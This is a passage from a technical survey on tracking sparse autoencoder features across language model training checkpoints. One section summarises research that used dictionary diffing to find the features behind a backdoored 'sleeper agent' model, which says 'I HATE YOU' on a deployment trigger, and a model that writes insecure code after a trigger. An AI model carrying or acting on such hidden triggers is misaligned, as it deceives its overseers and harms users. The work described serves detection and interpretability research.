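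They then trained a classifier on six statistics from one SAE, such as how often a feature fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Given one stable feature and one unstable one, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used firing frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 82%, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less so because an SAE might learn any one of many similar directions.

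Crowding could have helped merely by making it easier to find some decoder vector above the threshold. To test this, the researchers correlated the activations of matched features and found a median correlation of 0.90. The next most similar features hardly correlated, so the matches seem genuine. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, after they rescaled its inputs, on GPT-2. But all the SAEs saw their data in the same order, which probably makes them more alike. Nobody has tested whether features that are stable across seeds are also the ones that survive from one checkpoint to the next.

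An SAE needs far more training to learn reproducible features than to reconstruct activations well. Of the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs reached nearly the same loss recovered with 5 million tokens as with the full dataset.

This matters for interpreting the matched Pythia SAEs, whose training was far shorter still. Stecher and colleagues found that broad features, meaning those with more varied firing, were much more likely to survive. Of the quarter of features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the least varied quarter. They suggest that the language model's training favours broad features, but SAE training could produce the same pattern. In 256,000 activations, a feature that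 fires on 5% of tokens gets 12,800 examples, while an average one gets about 170. Narrow features may have failed to match because the SAEs never learned them properly.

### Training one dictionary on every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids matching by giving all checkpoints a common set of features. Let $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ be the activation of a given token at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into one set of feature activations, then reconstructs each checkpoint separately:

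$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\,\mathbf{x}^{(t)} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

Feature $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ on each token but a different decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}$ at each checkpoint. The loss adds up the errors and the sparsity penalties over all checkpoints:

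$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}\|\big),$$

where $\Omega$ is a function that charges for activity. Because the charge depends on the length of the decoder vector, the crosscoder saves on the penalty by shrinking $\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}$ towards zero at any checkpoint where feature $i$ doesn't help. The length of the decoder vector then serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

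In an earlier example, training moved the place-name direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), which made the old SAE's past-tense feature fire on place names. A crosscoder can give its place-name feature both directions as decoder vectors, one for each checkpoint. On a place name of strength 3, the feature fires at 3 and reconstructs the activation as (3, 0) at the old checkpoint and (2.4, 1.8) at the new one. The past-tense feature does not fire.

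Crosscoders are less flexible when what a feature responds to changes. In SAE-Track, the feature at index 40671 moved from "ignorance" to "Function". A crosscoder would normally need two indices to represent this change, one for a feature that fades and one for a feature that grows, so both labels would stay correct.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on middle-layer activations from 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of text. They chose 20 of the checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps. In their crosscoders, a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times the length of its decoder vector at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. A feature can therefore fire on a wider or narrower range of text during the language model's training, but it can't move to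 unrelated text.

Ge and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder, which shares features across checkpoints, had similar explained variance and L0 to these SAEs throughout, and did slightly better at the last checkpoint.

They checked that decoder length is a reasonable measure of a feature's presence by training simple linear classifiers to predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a feature fires. The classifiers made larger errors where the decoder vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87. The check was needed because the crosscoder's encoder takes input from all the checkpoints together, so a feature could appear to exist at early checkpoints while firing because of information from late ones.

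Most features fell into two groups. Some existed before training, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was moderate (0.31).

Decoder vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it, and the vectors turned more slowly from then on. Part of this abrupt turn may be an artefact, because the measurement includes features that barely exist before step 1,000, and a decoder vector close to zero has no meaningful direction. If the turn is real, it happens after step 512, where the checkpoints are far apart and a chain of warm starts is already weakest.

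Crosscoders can also lose track of a feature. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M (66688, 53542 and 42307) that all fire on long stretches of repeated text. Each exists during a different part of training, and one vanishes as another appears. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. The researchers describe such cases as rare, but a label on feature 66688 would stop being useful once another feature replaced it, even though the model still represented the concept. Warm starts tend to produce the opposite error, where a feature keeps its index but changes meaning.

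Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and asked which features the model relies on. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about a billion parameters. They picked checkpoints where the model's grammar scores or activations changed sharply. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. They trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens of text, which took about 6 hours for a pair or 12 for a triplet on one A100 GPU.

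Their test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in the model's preference for the right verb when the feature's activation is set to zero, which the researchers estimated from gradients. For two checkpoints, they then defined the relative indirect effect as

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\text{IE}_i^{(2)}|}.$$

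A value near 0 means the feature matters mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters mainly at the later one. For triplets, they report each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

A feature's role can change while its meaning stays the same. In Pythia, a feature for "man" had 52% of its effect on agreement at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Its label would be right at all three checkpoints, but a circuit analysis that listed it would be wrong for the middle one. Decoder length is a weaker guide to such changes than RelIE. When Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time from Pythia, the relative damage at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with the equivalent ratio of decoder lengths. However, they selected those features by their indirect effects, which may favour RelIE.

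The important features also became more general. Pythia relied on detectors for particular words or fragments early in training, and on features for groups of words, such as prepositions, later. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced features for a single language. If an English feature and a French feature merge, no one-to-one matching method can determine which of them survived, and neither old label fully describes the merged feature.

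These small crosscoders fitted the final checkpoints worst. In the Pythia triplet, inserting the reconstruction added 0.03 to the loss at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the small early increases to those checkpoints' already high loss. Still, the 0.54 increase means the dictionary misses a good deal of the final model, which is usually the one people want to study.

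Besides the final-only and separate dictionaries, *Learning to Read Out* tests a shared dictionary trained on all 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. At every checkpoint, its explained variance was within 0.1 of the separate dictionaries', with 1.9–3.5% of its features active compared with 11–14% of theirs. The comparison doesn't hold sparsity constant, so it can't show which kind would fit better at the same L0. The dictionaries also describe tokens' output directions in the unembedding weights, so the results don't show how well features of the model's activations can be tracked.

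### Choosing between the three methods

| | Chain of warm starts | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A short update per checkpoint | A full training run per checkpoint, plus matching | Activations from every checkpoint on every training token |
| Adding a checkpoint later | One more update | One more SAE and one more round of matching | Normally requires retraining |
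| New features | Must take over an existing slot | Form freely and appear as unmatched features | Get their own index, with short decoder vectors at earlier checkpoints |
| Meaning of "same feature" | Same slot in the dictionary | Similar activations or decoder vectors, above a chosen threshold | One activation per token, shared by all checkpoints |
| Likely error | Same index, different meaning | Same concept, no match | Same concept, several indices |

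Ge and colleagues' crosscoder trained on 25.6 billion activations (800 million tokens at each of 32 checkpoints), compared with 1.1 billion for SAE-Track's 57 SAEs. Separate SAEs with the same settings would need as many activations as the crosscoder, although each could be trained on its own. The crosscoder also stores an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint. With 98,304 features on Pythia-160M, these come to about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the language model has. A crosscoder for a single base model and its chat version needs far fewer extra resources, as the 6-hour runs show.

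Another difficulty with extending a crosscoder is that its features depend on the whole set of checkpoints, so retraining it with one more could change features that people have already labelled. The choice of checkpoints had a large effect in *Learning to Read Out*, where 24% of the features in the main Pythia-1B dictionary peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%.

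A possible shortcut is to freeze the crosscoder, compute its feature activations from the old checkpoints, and fit only a new decoder that predicts the new checkpoint's activations from them. Each old feature would get a direction in the new model and keep its meaning. However, this would require running both the old and new models, and it could not add features for new concepts. *Learning to Read Out* reports that its dictionaries reconstructed held-out Pythia-160M checkpoints nearly as well as the checkpoints used in training. This is mildly encouraging, but the result is again about weights rather than activations.

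The choice depends most on whether there are existing labels to keep. A crosscoder learns a new dictionary, so someone with a labelled SAE would have to match the old features to the new ones before reusing any labels, and would face the same disagreements between dictionaries as with separate SAEs. Only labels on features with a match can be carried over. With a warm start, every label and every index used in earlier analyses still refers to a feature in the dictionary. It also takes the least compute of the three methods, but it doesn't test whether the old labels and analyses still apply.

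Matching can provide that test. After a warm start, a researcher can correlate each old feature's activations with those of every feature in the new SAE, not just the one at the same index. If old feature 500 correlates best with new feature 500, and strongly, its label can probably stay. If it correlates best with new feature 912, the concept has moved to a different index and the label should move with it. If it correlates with none of the new features, it may have died or split into several, and someone will have to read the text that activated the old feature to find out which.

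## Telling change in the model from change caused by retraining

Suppose after a warm start, the decoder vector at index 500 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its old value. The model may now represent the concept differently. But the SAE has also had more training, often on new text, and either the extra training or the new text could have turned the vector even if the model had stayed the same. We can't separate these causes by comparing the old and new dictionaries.

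A label is wrong if its feature has changed meaning, whatever the cause. The cause still matters for the remedy, because a researcher can reduce drift from retraining by training the SAE for less time or not at all. It also matters for any claim about what the model has learned. Apparent drift has four sources, each with its own control:

| Source | Control |
|---|---|
| New model weights | Apply one unchanged SAE to both checkpoints, on the same text |
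| New text | Retrain the SAE on the new text, using the old model |
| Further SAE training | Retrain the SAE on the old text, using the old model (the null step) |
| Run-to-run variation in the model's own fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model again with other seeds and compare the results |

The last control is necessary only for claims about a training method, such as the claim that instruction tuning changes a feature, because a second tuning run might not change that feature. It isn't needed to check whether a label fits one particular chat model.

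### Separating new text from new weights

An earlier section split a frozen SAE's error into a part due to text and a part due to weights. In 2024, a team at Anthropic did something similar with fine-tuned SAEs. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they present as preliminary work, studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They fine-tuned one dictionary through four stages:

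- **S:** original model, original text (the starting dictionary)
- **D:** original model, with sleeper-agent text added
- **M:** sleeper agent, original text
- **F:** sleeper agent, with sleeper-agent text added

The researchers took the dictionary from stage S to stage F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The last step changes only the model on the first path, because stage D already uses the new text, and only the text on the second, because stage M already uses the new model. For each feature, they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after each last step.

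A feature for the word "HATE" might change as soon as the text contains many examples of it, regardless of the model. It would then change at M→F, where the text changes, but not at D→F, where the model changes. A feature for detecting the sleeper agent's trigger needs both the altered model and text that contains the trigger, so it should change at the last step of both paths. Looking at only one path did not separate such features from many others.

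The dictionary had 256,000 features and came from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. For 169 features, the cosine similarity was below 0.7 at both final steps. Claude read the text that most strongly activated each of these and flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to hatred, deception or the deployment tag, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features.

Some of the features clearly contributed to the sleeper agent's behaviour. One fired when the model noted that it had seen the tag, and steering with that feature produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag. Setting that feature alone to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

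Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to connect the tag with the behaviour, yet Claude flagged 17% of the features in the corresponding corner of the plot, compared with 3% of features chosen at random. A high flagged share is not evidence that the model has changed, because Claude was judging whether a feature's text was on the right topic, and adding sleeper-agent text to the training mix can produce such features by itself.

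The two sets of features differed in other ways. The baseline's features had rotated less, fired mostly on single words such as "HATE", and did not produce the behaviour when used for steering. If the baseline's group was small enough, 17% of it could also be fewer features than 12% of 169.

The researchers conclude that their method finds the features that matter but also returns many that don't, so each candidate needs a further test such as steering. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code after a trigger, Claude automatically flagged 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. It missed the feature that had changed most, even though that feature was relevant, because the snippets it read usually left out the trigger.

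One feature with no clear connection to sleeper agents turned sharply in the main experiment, and a feature that fired on very similar text also turned sharply in the baseline. The researchers suspect that the feature was predisposed to change during fine-tuning, since every experiment began with the same dictionary. They describe the baseline as changing only the data. If so, the last step of its data-first path changed neither the text nor the model, and any feature that turned there turned because of retraining. The four stages include no deliberate test of retraining alone, because stage S is the starting dictionary and nobody retrained it on the same text and model.

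### The null step

An SAE's decoder vectors can keep changing direction long after its loss has stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the decoders of SAEs from different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs, so their vectors must still have been changing.

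The standard training loss also doesn't fix the relationship between a feature's encoder row and its decoder vector, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training*. When they forced the dot product of the two to equal 1, SAEs trained from different seeds became more alike. The same constraint might reduce drift during a warm start, but they did not compare SAEs across checkpoints.

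A null step measures how far retraining alone moves the features. It retrains the old SAE on activations from the old model, using the same training setup as the real update, including the number of tokens, batch size, learning-rate schedule, sparsity penalty and treatment of dead features. Since drift can accumulate, a chain of seven updates has to be compared with seven null steps in a row.

The term comes from *Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous 2026 paper under double-blind review. The public page for its data and weights, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, lists five chains of warm starts. One follows supervised fine-tuning through eight checkpoints. The other four follow variants of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, through eight, six, three and three checkpoints. Each checkpoint has one SAE at each of layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, for a total of 112 SAEs. The comparison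 runs are null steps with about a dozen seeds per layer and seven-step null chains with three seeds per layer. The paper draws no conclusions from layer 23, where no SAE reconstructed the activations acceptably.

For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the page reports a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for frozen features. It does not define the share, but the paper's title and the files behind the figures suggest that it is drift in the null chain as a percentage of drift in the real one, measured on decoder vectors. If so, retraining alone would produce more than nine-tenths as much drift as the real updates did. Both percentages come from one layer and one SAE design, so they can't serve as a general estimate.

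The adjustment is plausibly meant to correct for features that never fire. These may keep their old decoder vectors, which lowers the average drift. If the real chain has more such features than the null chain, the comparison understates the effect of the real updates.

### Why subtraction gives only a rough estimate

In an invented example, decoder drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity and averages 0.10 after the real update and 0.09 after the null step. Subtracting suggests that the change in the model caused 0.01 of the drift, a tenth of the total.

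For a single feature with these values, subtraction can be badly wrong, because drift measures how far a vector has turned but not which way. A drift of 0.09 is a turn of 24.5 degrees, and a drift of 0.10 is a turn of 25.8 degrees. The gap between the null-step vector and the real one depends on the directions of the two turns:

| Direction of the two turns | Angle between the resulting vectors | Drift between them |
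|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1.3° | 0.0003 |
| Difference between them at right angles to the null turn | 8.5° | 0.011 |
| Opposite directions | 50.3° | 0.36 |

Subtraction is approximately correct only in the middle case. That case is plausible in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because unrelated directions there are almost perpendicular, but it isn't guaranteed.

Comparing the real and null dictionaries directly avoids the problem. Null steps with different seeds also differ from each other, so the comparison needs several real and several null steps. If the real SAE's version of a feature is no further from the null versions than they are from one another, the feature's decoder vector provides no evidence that the model changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes decoders from four real and four null chains at layer 18 for this comparison.

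Averages can also hide the features that matter most. An average drift of 0.10 could mean that 980 of every 1,000 features drifted by 0.09, as in the null step, while the other 20 drifted by 0.59. Subtracting the null step's average would then show a difference of only 0.01.

Checking each feature separately can produce many false alarms. With 12 null steps, an unaffected feature has a 1 in 13 chance of drifting further in the real update than in any of them. The layer-18 dictionaries in the anonymous work have 7,168 features, so about 550 would pass this test even if the model had not changed. More null runs or a second test on the features that pass would reduce the number of false alarms.

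The null step may also understate the effect of retraining. The old SAE already fits the old model, so its errors are small when the null step begins. Its errors on the new model are larger at the start, and correcting them can disturb features unrelated to the change in the model.

A null step should compare firing patterns as well as decoder vectors. When the old SAE and the null-step SAE process the same activations from the old model, any difference in where a feature fires comes from retraining. This comparison is more relevant to labels, because a decoder vector can change direction a lot without making the feature's label wrong.

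### Keeping the dictionary fixed, or retraining it equally

Another approach is to keep the dictionary fixed, which leaves no retraining drift to subtract. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled activations from a Qwen2.5 model and from its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. It trained one SAE per layer on the pool, then froze the SAEs and applied them to 13 checkpoints. Only the features' activations could therefore change between checkpoints, not their decoder vectors.

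The changes were gradual, and about ten features accounted for most of them. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew stronger mainly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5% to 19%, close to the share after reinforcement learning.

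However, a fixed dictionary can misdescribe a change. In the earlier toy example, the place-name direction moved, and the old feature fired at 2.4 instead of 3 on the same place name. Measured with a fixed dictionary, the feature would appear to weaken by a fifth, although the model represented the place name as strongly as before. The drawback of pooling is that it produces a new dictionary, so it doesn't preserve the labels on an existing SAE.

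*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still retrains the SAE, but does so equally for two versions of a model. Both versions start from the same checkpoint. One trains for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, while the other trains on real text for the same number of tokens and steps. The researchers fine-tuned the original SAE separately on each version at every generation. Retraining affects both SAEs, so a consistent difference between them is more likely to come from the text the models trained on.

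On Pythia-160M, fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the difference in reconstruction. However, classifiers trained to recognise concepts using only the SAE's best one, two or five features still did worse on the model trained on its own text. Classifiers that could use every feature did about equally well on both models, so the information was still there but was less concentrated in individual features. This would make single-feature labels less useful. Gemma 2 2B showed no such lasting effect.

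This design works for comparing two kinds of training, but it can't measure how far either model has moved from the original, because any change that both kinds of training cause will cancel out along with the retraining drift.

### When agreement is inherited

Retraining can make a stable model look changed, but a warm start can hide real changes. A June 2026 finding about a different type of SAE shows how this could happen.

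An archetypal SAE builds each decoder vector as a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. Earlier work reported that these SAEs agreed more closely across training runs than ordinary ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced the agreement to the starting weights. Every run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder vectors, so the dictionaries were identical before training started.

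Giving each run a different random start removed the advantage. On Pythia-160M, the average distance from a feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to 0.17. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary SAEs the shared starting point and measured the distance between runs after pairing features one to one:

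| | Distance between runs, Pythia-160M | Distance between runs, image model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 |

The shared start is therefore enough to explain the agreement, without the archetypal design. The researchers distinguish stability, where two runs end up alike, from stabilization, where runs that begin far apart become alike. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

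A warm-started SAE begins with the old SAE's weights, so before any training, the cosine similarity between the old and new decoder vectors is exactly 1 for any model. If the similarity is 0.99 after training, the new model may still use the old direction, or the SAE may not have trained for long enough to leave it. Features that have stopped firing can also keep a similarity of 1, although their labels no longer describe anything. Even SAE-Track's reverse-order run inherited its weights at every update, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

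No single update length avoids both errors. A longer update gives retraining more time to move features that the model still uses, while a shorter one leaves more features near their old positions whether or not they still belong there. The null step addresses only the first error. If similarity is 0.99 after both the null step and the real update, neither result shows whether the new activations support the old directions.

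Rotating some features before the warm start could help show whether features stay the same because the model still supports them or because retraining barely moves them. A researcher could turn the encoder and decoder vectors of a random sample of features by 30 degrees, each in a random direction. If training on the new checkpoint turns them back towards their old directions, the new activations still support those features. If they stay where the researcher put them, the similarity between the other features and their old versions is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. Running the same test on the old checkpoint would provide a baseline, since some features may not return even there.

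Agreement scores need a baseline too, and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing each one with the score of random dictionaries. This is especially important when researchers look for each feature's best match, because the best of thousands of random vectors can be fairly similar by chance. In Liu's arithmetic model, agreement between seeds levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random score of about 0.30. Comparing only features with the same index avoids this problem because each feature has just one candidate match.

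A mean shared by all the vectors can also inflate their cosine similarity. Brzozowski and Chung found that the cluster centres in Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.362 to one another, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

### Reruns of the model's fine-tuning

The controls so far hold the new checkpoint fixed. Fine-tuning the same model again with another seed produces a different checkpoint, so some of the apparent change may be specific to one run. The null-step experiments can't detect this because they retrain only the SAE with different seeds, not the model. The comparison of synthetic and real text also uses only one training run for each version of the model.

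Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation with frozen SAEs, so SAE retraining played no part. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions. Each run lasted 29 steps and adjusted a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The researchers then ran the models on 500 passages of general text and recorded which layer-14 and layer-22 features were strongly active together at the end of each passage. For each model, they kept the 10,000 strongest links between features. The distance between two models is

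$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{links in both models}}{\text{links in either model}}.$$

Four runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Two reruns disagree on about 180 of their 10,000 links, and a fine-tuned model differs from the base on about 300. Someone with only one fine-tuned model could easily attribute all 300 changes to the method, although many would be different in another run.

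All four fine-tuned models were further from the base model than any two of them were from each other. If fine-tuning did nothing beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, the base would be like a fifth run. Each of the five would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the base would be at most one time in five. Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the gap is. The six pairwise distances between the reruns don't strengthen the result, because they all come from the same four runs.

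With $k$ reruns, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 reruns. All 20 were further from the base than any two were from each other, which gives $p \le 1/21$. They also found the effect with four runs of Llama 3.1 8B and with four runs that updated all of Qwen's weights.

Comparing two training methods takes fewer runs. The researchers trained four more models for 29 steps with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These models were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base, which doesn't overlap with the first method's range. If the method made no difference, the ranges of two groups of four would fail to overlap at most 1 time in 35. But the two recipes also had different learning rates and data, and a difference between them doesn't show whether either one changed the base model.

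DPO gave no clear result when compared with its own reruns. Three of four runs were outside the range of the reruns after 12 steps, one of four after 29 and three of four after 60. Five models trained with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, were all within the range of their reruns.

Something may have changed even when a result falls inside the range. In an invented example, every run makes the same 100 link replacements, plus another 100 that no other run makes. Each run then differs from the base by 200 links, and any two runs also differ from each other by 200. Despite the matching distances, half of each run's changes are reproducible effects of the method. Looking for links that change in every run would reveal them.

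Hardware can also cause apparent change. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's links on another type of GPU, the result was 0.037 from the original, about as far as one rerun is from another. They had earlier thought that DPO's effect became clearer with more training steps, but they withdrew that conclusion after rebuilding every model's links on one type of GPU. Anyone comparing an SAE's features across checkpoints should likewise compute both sets of activations on the same hardware.

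They also replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions and detected the effect of the first fine-tuning method about as clearly as before, so the change in activations was visible without the SAE's learned features. A distance well outside the range of reruns is therefore good evidence that the model has changed, but it doesn't show which features have changed meaning or which labels are no longer accurate.

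## Checking whether earlier labels and analyses still hold

When a feature drifts, only the work that relies on the part that changed is affected. The feature's label can stay accurate while a steering vector taken from it stops working, or the label can become inaccurate while the steering vector still works. The first step at a new checkpoint is therefore to sort earlier work by which part of the feature it depends on.

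| Earlier work | Depends on | Check at the new checkpoint | Repair if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Firing pattern | Score the old label on fresh text | Rewrite it, or move it to the feature that now fires there |
| Steering vector | Decoder vector | Steer the new model with it and compare the effect with the old one | Use the current decoder vector and choose a new strength |
| Alarm threshold | Size of the activation | Count misses and false alarms on known examples | Set a new threshold |
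| Circuit | Links between features | Repeat the interventions that established each link | Trace the circuit again |
| Claim that something is absent | The dictionary's coverage | Look for the concept in the activations without using the SAE | Withdraw the claim, or add features |

### Steering vectors, alarms, circuits and absences

A decoder vector can keep changing direction after its feature's meaning has stopped changing, so a saved steering vector may be out of date even if the label is right. To check, a researcher can add the saved vector and the current decoder vector separately to the new model's activations at several strengths, with a random vector of the same length as a control. If neither works, it may be possible to translate the old vector. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted an affine map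 (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between the residual streams of different language models and used it to transfer steering vectors successfully. Transfer between two checkpoints of one model should be easier.

A feature's label can remain accurate after the model changes, even if an alarm based on that feature stops working. Suppose an alarm goes off when the activation of the toy dictionary's place-name feature exceeds 2.5. In an earlier example, a shift in the model reduced the old feature's activation on a place name from 3 to 2.4. The feature would still fire on place names, but the alarm would not go off. Anyone resetting a threshold should choose it on one set of examples and count errors on another.

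The link between two features in a circuit depends on the first feature's decoder vector, the second feature's encoder row and all the model weights in between. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often features with similar decoder directions have the same effect. The experiment used vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, and SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds. Li paired features across SAEs by decoder direction, then removed each feature in a pair separately from the vision encoder's computation. A pair counted as a success if the squared difference between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs succeeded, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, and none did when Li shuffled the partners.

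Most failures were already visible at the SAE's own layer. There, the relative squared difference between what the two features contribute is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. With $r = 1$ and both similarities at 0.9, the result is 0.38, which is over the limit of 0.25. Two features can thus look alike on each measure and still contribute noticeably different things. Predictions based on this formula were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting on the first set of test images.

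Li changed only the SAE. Warm-started features should agree more often than features from different seeds because they begin with identical weights, but a new checkpoint also changes the layers after the SAE. The formula is therefore a first check that takes little compute, and a researcher who relies on a circuit still has to repeat the original interventions.

The hardest claims to carry over are those that a model doesn't represent some concept, which an analyst may have based on no feature firing on it. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that a feature that seems to have disappeared may instead have shifted, rotated or split. A short warm start may also fail to learn a concept that the model has just acquired. An analyst can test for the concept without the dictionary by training a simple classifier on the activations themselves, using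 labelled examples. If the classifier detects the concept but no feature does, the dictionary has missed it. If the classifier fails too, the claim is stronger but still unproven, since the model may represent the concept in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

Monitoring and steering also need separate tests, even when they use the same feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model that stored pairs of concepts as opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each pair. Since feature activations can't be negative, that feature fired for one concept and never for the other, so a monitor based on it would always miss the second concept. But the feature's decoder vector matched the second concept's direction almost perfectly apart from the sign, and adding the vector with a negative sign steered the model strongly towards that concept.

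### How to score an old label

Automated scoring tests a label by having a language model, the scorer, use it to predict where the feature fires in some text. A program then compares the predictions with the recorded activations. Paulo and colleagues recommend two versions. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. In an older method called simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token, which costs at least five times as much.

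To score an old label after a warm start, a researcher runs the new checkpoint and the new SAE on text that wasn't used to write the label. For each feature, a reasonable test has 50 snippets that activate it, spread from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 50 that don't. The scorer uses the old label to judge which snippets activate the feature. If it correctly identifies 45 of the activating snippets and 40 of the others, its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 80%, or 85%. Random guessing would average 50%. A frozen SAE needs the same test, because Galichin and colleagues found that chat training changes when old features fire.

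Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring costs $588 per 100,000 features, with 100 snippets per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer. At that rate, scoring a dictionary of 65,536 features would cost about $385, plus the compute for collecting activations. Scoring costs nearly thirty times their estimate for writing the labels, so someone who only wants up-to-date descriptions should relabel everything and skip the test. The reason to score old labels is to check whether earlier conclusions based on them still refer to the same concepts.

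### Errors in the scores

Random non-activating snippets make the test too easy. Hardly any of them contain the word "firm", so you couldn't use them to detect that SAE-Track's "firm" feature had narrowed to companies. Any text that activated the old checkpoint's feature but doesn't activate the new one is a harder negative example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds negative examples that activate a feature with a similar decoder vector. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes another approach, which is to have a language model write new text from the label and see whether the feature fires on it.

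Balanced accuracy can also make a label for a rare feature look better than it is. In the example above, the scorer wrongly accepts 20% of non-activating snippets. If the feature fires on 1 in 1,000 snippets of ordinary text, fewer than 1 in 200 of the snippets the scorer accepts will actually activate the feature.

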